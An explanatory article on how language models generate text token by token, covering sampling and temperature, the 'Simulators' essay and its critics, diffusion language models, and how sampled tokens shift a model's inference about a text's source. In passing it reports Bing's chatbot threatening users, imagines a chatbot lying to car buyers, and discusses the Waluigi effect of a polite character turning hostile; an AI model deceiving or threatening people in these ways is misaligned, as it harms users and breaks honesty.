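# How generating text one token at a time shapes what language models represent and simulate

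## How a language model writes text one token at a time

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each thing that could come next. To produce an essay or a conversation, a second, much simpler program picks one of these, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This procedure is called autoregressive generation, and each complete text it produces is called a rollout. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) say that left-to-right models like this are the most common language models now in use.

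### Tokens, context and the forward pass

At each step, a language model predicts the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. English text takes roughly one token per word, often with the space included. Other languages need more tokens per word. In a German example from Jurafsky and Martin, taken from the title of a paper by Einstein, 12 words take 27 tokens, and *Trägheit* ("inertia") alone takes three. A single long word can therefore require several predictions.

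The context is all the tokens the model can use when it predicts the next one. In current models, it can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A user's question, a company's hidden instructions, web search results and the model's own earlier output are all in the same sequence. If developers want the model to treat speakers differently, they have to add markers to the text, which are also tokens.

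A forward pass is one run of the network, from the context to a probability for every possible next token. The program first replaces each token with its index number in the vocabulary, then replaces each index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that the network has learned to associate with that token. Each layer of the network then transforms these lists in turn. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, the layers include an operation called attention, which lets the computation at each token use information from the tokens before it. Attention gives each earlier token a weight and mixes in what the network has computed there, in proportion to that weight.

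### From scores to a chosen token

The last layer puts out one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … )

where uᵢ is the logit of token i. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the context "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

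Whoever runs the model can reshape this distribution before anything gets picked. The usual control is the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits, which squares the ratio between any two probabilities and so favours the front-runner. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and flattens the distribution. For the same four words:

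| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it produces the same text every time from the same context. Jurafsky and Martin report that the results are generic and often repetitive. Plain sampling at temperature 1 produces strange sentences because, although each odd token is very unlikely, the vocabulary contains so many that one is chosen fairly often. Most systems therefore lower the temperature, exclude the least likely tokens before sampling, or do both.

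### The loop

Generation repeats four steps: predict, sample, append, and go back to the start. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes one turn of it in two short formulas:

yₙ₊₁ ~ softmax(z(sₙ) / T)

sₙ₊₁ = (sₙ, yₙ₊₁)

Here sₙ is the context after n tokens, z(sₙ) the logits the network computes from it, T the temperature, and the sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The second line says only that the new context is the old one with the new token on the end. The network's weights, the numbers that training has set, stay the same throughout. Between one turn and the next the only new information is the token just added. (In practice the program also stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it need not compute them again.)

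A small example with invented numbers shows what this does. Let the context be "The door opened and a", and suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "nurse" 0.3 and "draught" 0.2. To sample, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything up to 0.5 means "dog", from there to 0.8 means "nurse", and the rest means "draught". It draws 0.62, so the token is "nurse", and the program appends it. The second forward pass starts from "The door opened and a nurse". Its predictions look nothing like the ones that "dog" would have led to:

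| Second token | if the first was "dog" | if the first was "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| barked | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| ran | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| spoke | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| anything else | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The next random number is 0.41, which lands on "spoke" in the right-hand column but would have landed on "ran" in the left-hand column. On the third pass, the model starts from "The door opened and a nurse spoke" and gives "softly" a probability of 0.5. The computer draws 0.30, which selects "softly", so three passes through the loop have produced "nurse spoke softly". A random number unrelated to nurses or dogs determined the first word, and the model then treated that word exactly as it would have treated one typed by a person.

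How likely was that phrase? The chain rule of probability gives the answer for a text of any length:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

or, written compactly, the product over i of p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The upright bar means "given". For the three words above, taking the opening of the sentence as given, the product is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. The rule is exact, with no assumption that distant words are unrelated, and it holds for any probability distribution over sequences. A model that only ever predicts the next token has thereby assigned a probability to every whole text that its vocabulary can spell. It works in the other direction too. If the program samples each token at temperature 1, whole texts come out as often as the product says they should, and "nurse spoke softly" would turn up in about 12 rollouts out of 100.

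The rule also means that the probability of an early word already takes into account the words that could come after it. If the model's predictions fit the texts it learned from, the 0.3 for "nurse" is the combined probability of all the continuations that begin with "nurse".

But picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely text. In the example, greedy decoding picks "dog", then "barked". If the top choice after that is "twice", at 0.3, the phrase has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, half that of "nurse spoke softly". Lowering the temperature makes the loop more likely to produce "dog barked twice", because temperature acts on each prediction separately, not on the whole text.

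*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the possible continuations of a text as a tree. Each token that could come next is a branch, each branch divides again, and a rollout is a single path from the root. A user who goes back to an earlier point and samples again will usually get a different path, and can keep several paths and compare them with a suitable interface.

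### The same loop with older predictors

People generated text this way long before they had neural networks to do it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) built strings of English from tables of how often letters and words occur. For strings in which each letter depended on the one before, he used a book instead of tables. He opened it at random and wrote down a letter, then turned to another page, read until he found that letter again, and wrote down the letter that followed it. He searched for this new letter on a third page, and so on. The book served as the probability distribution, and each letter he wrote down became the context for the next.

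Shannon's letters came out as near-English, such as "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE". When he used whole words, each depending only on the previous one, he got "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". He noticed that his samples stayed coherent over about twice the range his statistics covered. He would have liked to go further, but wrote that the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

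Neural networks later automated this work. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict text one character at a time, then fed each sampled character back in as the next input. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers forward from character to character, which gives it a memory of what came earlier. After a few hours of training on the works of Shakespeare, one network wrote speeches with speakers' names in capitals and a passable imitation of the verse, though little of it made sense. Another, trained on raw Wikipedia pages, opened and closed formatting tags in the correct nested order and made up a web address. The loop has barely changed since 1948, but the predictor has gone from a table of letter pairs to a network with billions of weights that can use a whole book as context.

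### Training on text that already exists

Learning to predict does not involve the loop, because each prediction is made from the true text and not from earlier guesses. Shannon's 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, describes a game that works the same way. A person guesses an unfamiliar passage letter by letter. When a guess is wrong, the experimenter supplies the correct letter before the player goes on, so the player always continues from the true text. In one passage of 129 letters, the player got 89 right. More context helped. In a set of 100 samples from a book, the first guess was right 36 times when the player knew the two preceding letters, and 80 times in a similar test with 100 letters known.

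Developers train language models with a method called teacher forcing. At every position in a text, the model gets the true preceding tokens and predicts the next one. The training program then calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text is "So long and thanks for all" and the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44, the loss at that position is 0.82. If the model had given it only 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53. The program averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

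During training, the model's next input is the true next token, whatever the model predicted. Karpathy illustrates this with a network learning the single word "hello". Given "h", the untrained network scores "o" highest, at 4.1, and the correct letter "e" only at 2.2. Training raises the score for "e" slightly. The next input is still "e", because that is the next letter of "hello", so training never covers what would have followed if the network had written "o".

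Training on existing text requires no labeling because the text already contains the correct next tokens. If each letter is a token, a five-letter word provides four training examples. Training is also fast because all the true tokens are known in advance, so a transformer can compute its predictions for every position in a document in parallel. During generation, it must produce each token before it can predict the next. However, the model sees only true preceding tokens in training and first has to predict from its own output when someone runs it. This mismatch can greatly affect the generated text.

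### Base models and assistants

A model that has had only this kind of training is called a base model. It continues documents, and a request is the beginning of one. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English, writing that the dog crossed the road. Both are plausible predictions, since many web pages are lists of exercises. A different layout can bring out the answer. If the prompt is laid out as a quiz, with "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it, "Charles" is a likely next token, and once "Charles" is in the context, "Darwin" is likely to follow.

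The chat assistants most people know begin as base models and then go through further training. Developers first train the model to predict good responses to a large collection of instructions. They then train it to favour responses that people or other models have preferred, and finally reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums. The first of these stages still uses teacher forcing, but the later ones can use responses sampled from the model itself. Most finished assistants have therefore learned from their own output, unlike base models trained on human text.

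Further training changes the model's probabilities but not the loop. An assistant answers a question by predicting a token, appending it and predicting again, until it produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The program then waits for the user's reply and adds it to the same context. A base model can imitate an assistant fairly well without further training. As Shanahan and colleagues describe, the context only needs to start with a short description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, after which the user's words alternate with the model's.

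## The argument that generating text is running a simulation

In September 2022, a writer using the name janus posted an essay called "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. Janus argued that sampling repeatedly from a language model amounts to running a simulation. In this view, the model supplies the rule by which the text changes, and the characters in the text are part of what is simulated. Many people who study language models have since adopted this vocabulary, including Shanahan and colleagues, who used it in their account of chatbots as role-play.

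Writers on AI risk had mostly imagined advanced AI as an agent, which pursues goals, or an oracle, which gives true answers to questions. Janus wanted to replace these ideas. A base model fits neither well. Its training favours realistic continuations, so it tends to continue a post on a conspiracy forum with more conspiracy theories. With the same weights, it can continue a story about a general who wants a war and then one about a diplomat trying to prevent it.

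### From a single prediction to a process

The argument starts from the fact that a language model takes in a text and returns a token, which can be added to the text to make the next input. A program that labels photographs, by contrast, takes in a picture and returns a word such as "cat", which it cannot use as its next input. Janus illustrated the language model's case with the sentence "The answer is a question". In training, the model predicts "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on, so each word is the answer to one question and then part of the next. Anyone with the trained model can keep asking what comes next and adding the answer to the text for as long as they like.

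Being able to run forever does not make a program a simulation of anything, since a program that added "the" to every text could also do that. The second step of the argument depends on the training loss, which is a proper scoring rule. This means that a model gets the lowest average loss by giving the true probabilities. Suppose that after a certain opening, "dog" comes next in 70% of documents and "nurse" in the other 30%. A model that gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "nurse" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. If it instead gives "dog" 0.9 and "nurse" 0.1, the average rises to 0.76, because the loss on each "nurse" is now much higher. If it gives "dog" a probability of 1, the first "nurse" makes the loss infinite.

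Training pushes the model to match the probabilities with which human text continues, including how unpredictable it is. Janus called this the simulation objective. A model that got every next-token probability right would also produce whole texts with the right frequencies, by the chain rule of probability. The lower the loss, the harder it should be to distinguish the model's output from training documents.

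Here janus drew an analogy with physics. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, and what happens depends on the conditions they apply to. Physicists inferred these laws from examples of things that moved, fell or collided. If they had had unlimited examples from every possible starting point, they could have counted outcomes, as Shannon's tables counted pairs of letters. Because their examples were limited, they needed a compact rule, which also covers situations that nobody has observed. In the analogy, each training document is one observed trajectory, and the trained model is the inferred law. Most prompts that people write don't appear in the training text, but the model can still continue them.

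The analogy is weak in one respect, as janus acknowledged, because a physical law acts on the complete state of a system, while a text leaves out nearly everything about the situation it describes. "The door opened and a nurse spoke softly" doesn't specify the year, the country or what is wrong with the patient. The model has to treat the words as partial evidence about the situation, and it settles a detail only when a later token depends on it.

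### The rule and what runs under it

In janus's terms, the simulator is the fixed prediction rule, and a simulacrum is anything that appears and develops in text produced by running that rule, such as a character, a conversation or the weather in a story.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a simple example of the difference. It is played on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. Certain arrangements of five live cells, called gliders, reappear every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Moving and colliding with other patterns are things a glider does, not things the rule does, and the rule doesn't mention gliders. The same rule also produces patterns that stay still and patterns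 that die out.

Janus thought people kept confusing a language model, which is the simulator, with the simulacra it produces. When a student fails an exam, we blame the student's knowledge and not the laws of physics that governed the student's pen, since another student can pass under the same laws. But when a language model gives a wrong answer, people often conclude that the model does not know the right one. In Janus's view, a test with one prompt measures only one simulacrum. Janus pointed to tests on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, in which changing the prompt changed the score. Laying out a list-sorting task as Python code raised accuracy by 400%, and reordering the worked examples in a prompt moved results on some benchmarks by up to 30%.

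The same distinction applies to goals. Janus proposed what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aim and with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor need not produce cleverer characters, since predicting a fool well means getting the foolishness right. Several characters with opposed aims can appear in one scene, and all of them can vanish when the chapter ends. (Janus also held that the model has no incentive to steer its own future input, a claim that depends on how developers train it.)

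Janus objected to an older description of such a model as a copy of human behaviour, with the prompt selecting which human to copy. The objection was that the prompt changes as the model generates text. In the earlier example, the user wrote "The door opened and a". Once the program has sampled "nurse", the prompt for the next prediction is a story with a nurse in it, which nobody chose. Each new token changes the prompt again, so after a few hundred tokens, most of what determines the next prediction may be text that the loop produced, about a character with no counterpart in the training data.

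### Role-play without an actor

Shanahan and colleagues applied these ideas to chatbots. They wanted people to be able to use ordinary words such as "thinks" and "wants" about a chatbot without concluding that the network has a mind like a human one. They suggest treating the chatbot as playing a part. Suppose a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup states that France are the champions. On their account, the model has no belief about football and is playing a helpful, knowledgeable person, who would have said France in 2018.

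In the simplest version, the part is a single character, described in the hidden text that opens the conversation. But an actor studies a role before performing it, whereas a base model has only the context, which grows as the conversation continues, so they argue that improvised theatre is a better comparison. A user can unintentionally add text that outweighs the original description. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for others. Rejected lovers and rebellious machines are stock figures in the fiction that models learn from, so a conversation that starts to resemble one of those stories makes the matching character more likely.

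Their more careful version replaces the single character with a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which they call a superposition of simulacra. They explain it with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and answers every question about that object. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" doesn't write one down, and each of its answers only has to be consistent with the ones before it. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

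This is a good test because the network and the context are the same both times. If the earlier text had fixed one object, that object would have had nearly all the probability in both replies. The test is weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, which might represent a dozen candidate objects or none until the final question. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on that. They also point out that a chatbot can commit to an object if it first writes the name somewhere the player cannot see. Current assistants that write out private reasoning before they reply can do this.

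Regenerating replies can also help distinguish kinds of false statement. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers to the same question should vary widely. If it is playing an honest character who has the facts wrong, the answers should mostly agree. A deceptive character's answers may agree too, but they should change with the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that sells used cars and has learned that one buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows the reverse. To cheat both, it has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so someone who poses as each buyer in turn can catch it.

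They limit the account to base models and say that the effect of further training on it is unclear. If training rewards one character heavily enough, the distinction between the simulator and that character may become less clear. They also define the simulator slightly differently from janus, counting the sampling procedure and the user interface as parts of it.

### Whether the network has to simulate anything inside

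Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, concluded in a review of janus's essay that its central claim is wrong. In his view, a simulator predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that rule repeatedly up to the time in question. A network can predict the next word of a letter without doing this for the person who wrote it. The objection draws on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which uses examples of texts that are much harder to predict than to write.

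A cryptographic hash function turns any phrase into a short string of random-looking characters, called a hash. Computing the hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the phrase from it. Suppose a web page prints a hash followed by its pre-image, the phrase it came from. The author began with the phrase, computed the hash, and pasted the two in reverse order. A model that reads from left to right sees the hash first. To predict the phrase with confidence, it would have to break the hash function, which the author never had to do. Imitating the author's work perfectly would not help, because the author already knew the phrase before the text began.

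Yudkowsky makes the same argument about text that gives a product of two large primes followed by the primes, and about the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what the researchers had to run an experiment to learn. People also spend hours writing text that a model has to predict in a fixed number of layers per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human writer, and that a network that did it well would probably not think as humans do. Habryka adds that even people playing a part do a lot of work that is not simulation. An actor in a period drama may consciously reason about the history, or solve a problem with modern knowledge and then adjust the solution to suit the character.

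The hash page also shows what training does when a model cannot make the ideal prediction. If the hash has 64 characters, each drawn from 16 possibilities, a model that cannot break the function does best to give every possibility 1/16, for a loss of 2.77 per character and about 177 in all. A model could write a convincing page by choosing a phrase internally, computing its hash, and printing the hash followed by the phrase. But if it did this in training, it would confidently predict the hash of its own phrase when the document contained the hash of another, and its loss would be very high. Training therefore removes this habit. The trained model writes 64 random characters and then a phrase that does not match them, which no honest author would do, even though each prediction is as good as it can be without breaking the function.

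Defenders of the essay reply that Habryka misidentifies where the simulation happens. On their reading, the text is the state of the simulated world, adding one token is one step, and the network as a whole serves as the law of physics, however it computes that step. They compare the network with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that learned from past records to predict the atmosphere's next state from its recent ones. Forecasters run GraphCast step by step to get a ten-day forecast, though it never solves the equations of air flow that traditional weather models use.

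This reply answers the objection as Habryka put it, but it limits what the simulation claim can support. If "simulation" describes only the sampled text, then a convincing nurse in a rollout is no evidence that the network contains a working model of a nurse. It also doesn't follow that a model which simulates humans must stay within human ability, because the training loss keeps rewarding better predictions well past that level, as the primes and hashes show. The claim that rollouts come to look like training documents holds for an ideal predictor, but a real one can fall short in ways that affect the whole text, as it does on the hash page.

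Habryka went further, arguing that if any rule that takes its own output as input counts as a simulator, then AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, is one too, and the word conveys very little. A defender answered that AlphaZero can't be given the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in his style, because its training favours winning moves over likely ones. A language model is so easy to redirect with a prompt because it is trained to predict varied human text. The defender granted that the simulator picture is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction, only more convenient. One can guess what a base model will write by asking what sort of process probably produced the text so far and what that process would produce next. This method works for most ordinary prose but fails for large primes.

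Yudkowsky's argument that these models are predictors and not simulators is also incomplete. One reader noted in a review that the post's arguments concern the training task, although its title describes the trained network. The difficulty of the task does not show how the network performs it. Only evidence from inside the network could show that, and neither essay provides any.

### Whether the text has to grow from left to right

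Janus defined a simulator by its training, without reference to any particular design of network, and closed the essay with a table of "quasi-simulators" that have some of GPT's properties and lack others. These are some of the entries:

| System | Generates rollouts | Rule differs from what it simulates | Random | Treats its input as partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | yes | yes | yes | yes |
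| BERT | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Diffusion models | no | yes | yes | yes |
| SimCity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Game of Life | yes | yes | no | no |

SimCity, a city-building game, keeps a full record of its city, so it doesn't need to infer what kind of city it is. BERT, a Google model from 2018, has to infer missing words from the text on both sides of each blank, but its designers did not build it to write text from scratch. Diffusion models, which at that time mainly generated images, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, a process Janus did not count as a rollout.

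Diffusion models now write text as well, and the most common kind is a close relative of BERT. As Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) explain in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, the main change is to hide a random share of the tokens in each training text, anywhere from almost none to all of them. For a share t, the model's training maximises the right-hand side of

log p(text) ≥ average of (1/t) × log p(hidden tokens | visible tokens)

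where the average runs over values of t between 0 and 1 and over random choices of which tokens to hide. If t is 0.25, the training program hides about 25 tokens in a text of 100 and multiplies the score by four to compensate. To generate, the program starts with a row of blanks, has the model predict all of them, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats. Each pass takes in a partly blank text and returns a less blank one, so the output is again a valid input. The first step of janus's argument therefore needs a loop, but no particular direction.

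A left-to-right model gives the exact probability of a text through the chain rule, while the formula above gives only a lower bound. Choosing several tokens in one pass can also produce combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose a two-word text is "she sells" half the time and "they sell" the other half. A model that fills both blanks at once gives "she" and "they" 0.5 each in the first position, and "sells" and "sell" 0.5 each in the second. Because the two words are chosen independently, half the results are "she sell" or "they sells". If the program fills one blank and runs the model again, the second prediction can use the first word, which avoids these errors.

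*PIG* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up masked diffusion models, measures the trade-off in runs of the model. Filling k blanks one at a time takes k runs, while filling them together takes only one but doesn't let the model update its predictions after each choice. *Masked Language Flow Models* (2026) gives the loss of these updates as the reason masked diffusion still needs many passes to write well. Feeding chosen tokens back into the model is what keeps a text consistent, and the tokens can be chosen in any order.

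Left to right is a bad order for solving some problems. In a Sudoku puzzle, the top left square may be the last one that can be worked out. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that one masked model's accuracy on Sudoku rose from under 7% to about 90% with a better choice of which squares to fill first. The masked model then beat left-to-right models that had seven times as many parameters, even though those models had been trained on the order in which to solve the puzzles.

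Left-to-right sampling is also irreversible, because each sampled token stays in the context. Plain masked diffusion has the same limitation, since a blank stays filled once the model has predicted it. Kuleshov and colleagues describe two ways to allow revision. The program can blank out some finished tokens and have the model predict them again, or it can start from random words instead of blanks, so that the model may replace any word at any pass. Revision greatly improves quality. On a measure of how closely samples resemble human text, where higher is better, plain masked diffusion scored 0.04. With re-blanking, it scored 0.40 after 1,024 passes and 0.66 after 4,096, while a left-to-right model scored 0.76.

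DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google, starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and turns it into text in about 12 passes on average, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). At each pass, the program keeps the tokens that the model is confident about and replaces the others with new random ones. When the canvas settles, the program appends it to the context and starts another. The model still generates text in a loop, but each step adds 256 tokens instead of one and contains a second loop, in which time runs from noise to finished text.

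This inner loop fits the third part of janus's argument poorly. In a left-to-right rollout, the model computes events in roughly the order they happen in the story, so it writes the nurse opening the door before it writes her speaking. Halfway through a canvas, the model has a rough draft of all 256 tokens, and the nurse's last words may be settled while her entrance is still noise. The draft evolves under the rule, and the nurse is a feature of the draft. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) confirms that later tokens can influence earlier ones and that the model can reverse a choice partway through. It also reports early evidence of reasoning that does not follow the order of the text. Still, most of the model's likely candidates at intermediate passes were guesses at the final words for the same position or a nearby one.

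After an ordinary sampling step, the context keeps only the chosen token, not the alternatives. DiffusionGemma also passes on a list of numbers for each position, which is the average of the possible tokens' embeddings weighted by their probabilities. Two canvases with the same text can therefore develop differently. Engels and colleagues found that little of this extra information matters, because the model did as well on their benchmarks when only the eight most likely tokens were kept at each position. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that also carries over the network's internal activations, which improved the output of several models.

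The distinction between simulator and simulacrum still holds for diffusion models, since one set of weights can produce any number of characters. The prompt also still changes as the model writes, because each pass alters the input to the next. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4, a left-to-right model. DiffusionGemma allows a direct comparison of the two procedures because it can still write one token at a time with only a small loss of quality. The choice of sampling program determines whether its characters take shape word by word or all at once.

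## How each generated token narrows what the model expects

A language model must infer the source of a text, meaning the author, genre or process that could have produced it, from the words alone. If the opening of a news story could be the work of a reporter or a satirist, a good prediction allows for both, in proportion to how likely each one is. As a rollout gets longer, more of its words are the model's own samples, but the model uses them as evidence about the source just as it would use anyone else's words.

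In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2023) objected that janus's term "simulation" suggests the model runs one particular world with one particular person in it. Greenblatt's counterexample is a prompt that begins "NEW YORK—After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". Many people at many newspapers could have written that, and the next-token probabilities have to cover all of them. From a few quick samples, Greenblatt estimated that code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, assigned about a 90% probability to the text being from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Many tokens later, the text might identify the newspaper with certainty but still not show which of its writers wrote it, or in what year.

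One reader replied that they had always taken a simulation to be a distribution over worlds, much like the superposition of characters that Shanahan and colleagues describe. Greenblatt agreed that janus meant this and called the objection narrow and pedantic. So the two sides disagree about terminology but agree that the model's predictions average over many possible sources. A small calculation shows how that average changes when the model starts reading its own output.

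### Two possible authors

Suppose there are only two sources, and each writes only the words "sun" and "rain". Source A writes "sun" with probability 0.8 and source B with probability 0.2. The sources are equally likely at the start, so an exact predictor gives "sun" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Say the program samples "sun". Bayes' rule gives the new probability of A:

p(A | sun) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

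The predictor now gives "sun" 0.68 for the next token. If "sun" comes up again, the probability of A rises to 0.94. Each "sun" multiplies the odds on A by four and each "rain" divides them by four, so only the difference between the two counts matters. These are the possible results after two tokens:

| Text so far | How often it occurs | Probability of A | Probability that "sun" is next |
|---|---|---|---|
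| sun sun | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| one of each | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| rain rain | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Two-thirds of runs already point strongly to one source. After 20 tokens, a typical run has 16 of one word and 4 of the other, which puts the odds for one source at about 17 million to one. Only about one run in 500 has ten of each word.

No real author has supplied any information here. The first "sun" came from a random number, and the predictor then became more confident that A was writing. Even so, the average probability of A over all runs has not moved: 0.34 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.34 × 0.06 = 0.50. This holds for any number of sources and any vocabulary. The predictor samples token x with probability p(x), and x changes the probability of A to p(A) × p(x | A) / p(x). In the average over all tokens, p(x) cancels:

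Σ p(x) × p(A) × p(x | A) / p(x) = p(A) × Σ p(x | A) = p(A)

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. An exact predictor sampled at temperature 1 therefore settles on a source within each run but has no bias across runs. By the chain rule, it produces each text as often as someone who tosses a coin at the start and has either A or B write everything. In The Onion's case, if the 90% is right, about nine rollouts in ten should be Onion stories.

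The averages can also mislead. A forecast of 50% "sun" at every future position is correct across all runs, but hardly any long run is close to 50% "sun". Half of the long runs are about 80% "sun" and the other half about 20%.

### Lower temperatures favour some sources

The cancellation depends on the program drawing each token with exactly the probability the predictor gave it. A lower temperature breaks this condition. Suppose the prior probability of A is 0.60, so that "sun" has 0.56 and "rain" 0.44. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares both numbers and rescales them, which raises "sun" to 0.618. The probability of A becomes 0.857 after "sun" and 0.273 after "rain", so its average after one token is

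0.618 × 0.857 + 0.382 × 0.273 ≈ 0.63

At temperature 1, the same sum gives 0.60. At temperature 0.5, the bias grows over the next few tokens, and about 65% of runs eventually settle on A. Those runs then write "sun" 94% of the time, while A would write it only 80% of the time, so the text exaggerates A's preference for "sun". With greedy decoding, all runs settle on A, because "sun" is the more likely token at the start and every "sun" makes the next one more likely.

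Low temperatures favour predictable sources as well as those that start out more likely. Suppose one source always writes "sun", another chooses evenly among ten weather words including "sun", and the two start out equally likely. At temperature 1, the probability of the first source stays at 0.50 on average. At temperature 0.5, it rises to an average of 0.85 after a single token, because "sun" is already much more probable than any of the other nine words and the lower temperature widens that gap.

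### The Waluigi effect

In 2023, Cleo Nardo argued on LessWrong that when a language model plays a well-behaved character, the conversation should tend to shift to a badly behaved one and stay there. Nardo called this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo reasoned that a model playing a well-behaved assistant also has to give some probability to a bad character who is only pretending to be good. A single bad act rules out the good character, but good behaviour never rules out the pretender.

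The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow for an exact predictor at temperature 1. Suppose the good character never insults anyone, the pretender does so in one reply out of ten, and the pretender has a prior probability of 0.10. The first reply contains an insult with probability 0.01, which raises the pretender's probability to 1. With probability 0.99 the reply is polite, and the pretender's probability falls to 0.091. The average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091 = 0.10, which equals the prior, because the frequent small decreases offset the rare large increases. After 50 polite replies in a row, the pretender's probability is about 1 in 1,750. However long the conversations run, only one in ten will ever contain an insult.

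The claim still fails in this example at a lower temperature. If a temperature of 0.5 acted on whole replies, it would cut the chance of an insult in the first reply from 1% to about 0.01%, so the average would move towards the good character.

The claim can still be true for other reasons. Characters in stories change, and a trusted friend who turns out to be a traitor is a more familiar figure than a traitor who turns out to have been loyal. If the stories in the training data gave a good character a 1% chance of turning bad at each reply, and no chance of turning back, 63% of them would have turned within 100 replies. The exact predictor would reproduce this drift, so whether it exists depends on how often characters in the training texts turn bad and how often they reform. Users can also cause drift. The model didn't sample their messages, so the average need not hold when a user keeps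 asking for insults. It also need not hold for real models, because they are not exact predictors.

### Belief states inside the network

Real sources also change as they write. A story moves from description to dialogue, and a proof from assumptions to conclusions. The hidden Markov model is a common mathematical description of this. It is a process with a set of states that a reader can't see. At each step, it produces a token and moves to another state according to fixed probabilities. A reader's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the text so far.

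*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who starts in the middle assigns a probability of 1/3 to each position in the cycle. If the first digit they see is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. If the second digit is also 1, that second digit must be the random one, so the reader knows their position and that 0 comes next.

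If the second digit is 0 instead, two positions remain, equally likely. The next digit then has even odds of being 0 or 1, as the first digit did. But the reader's belief state differs from the initial one, because the next digit will now reveal the position. A predictor that stored only its next-token probabilities could not tell these two belief states apart, and would predict less well one step later.

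The general rule for updating a belief state η, written as a row of probabilities, after a token x is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

For each pair of states, the table T(x) holds the probability of writing x and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the **1** in it is a column of ones. With two states that never change into each other, the formula reduces to the calculation for A and B.

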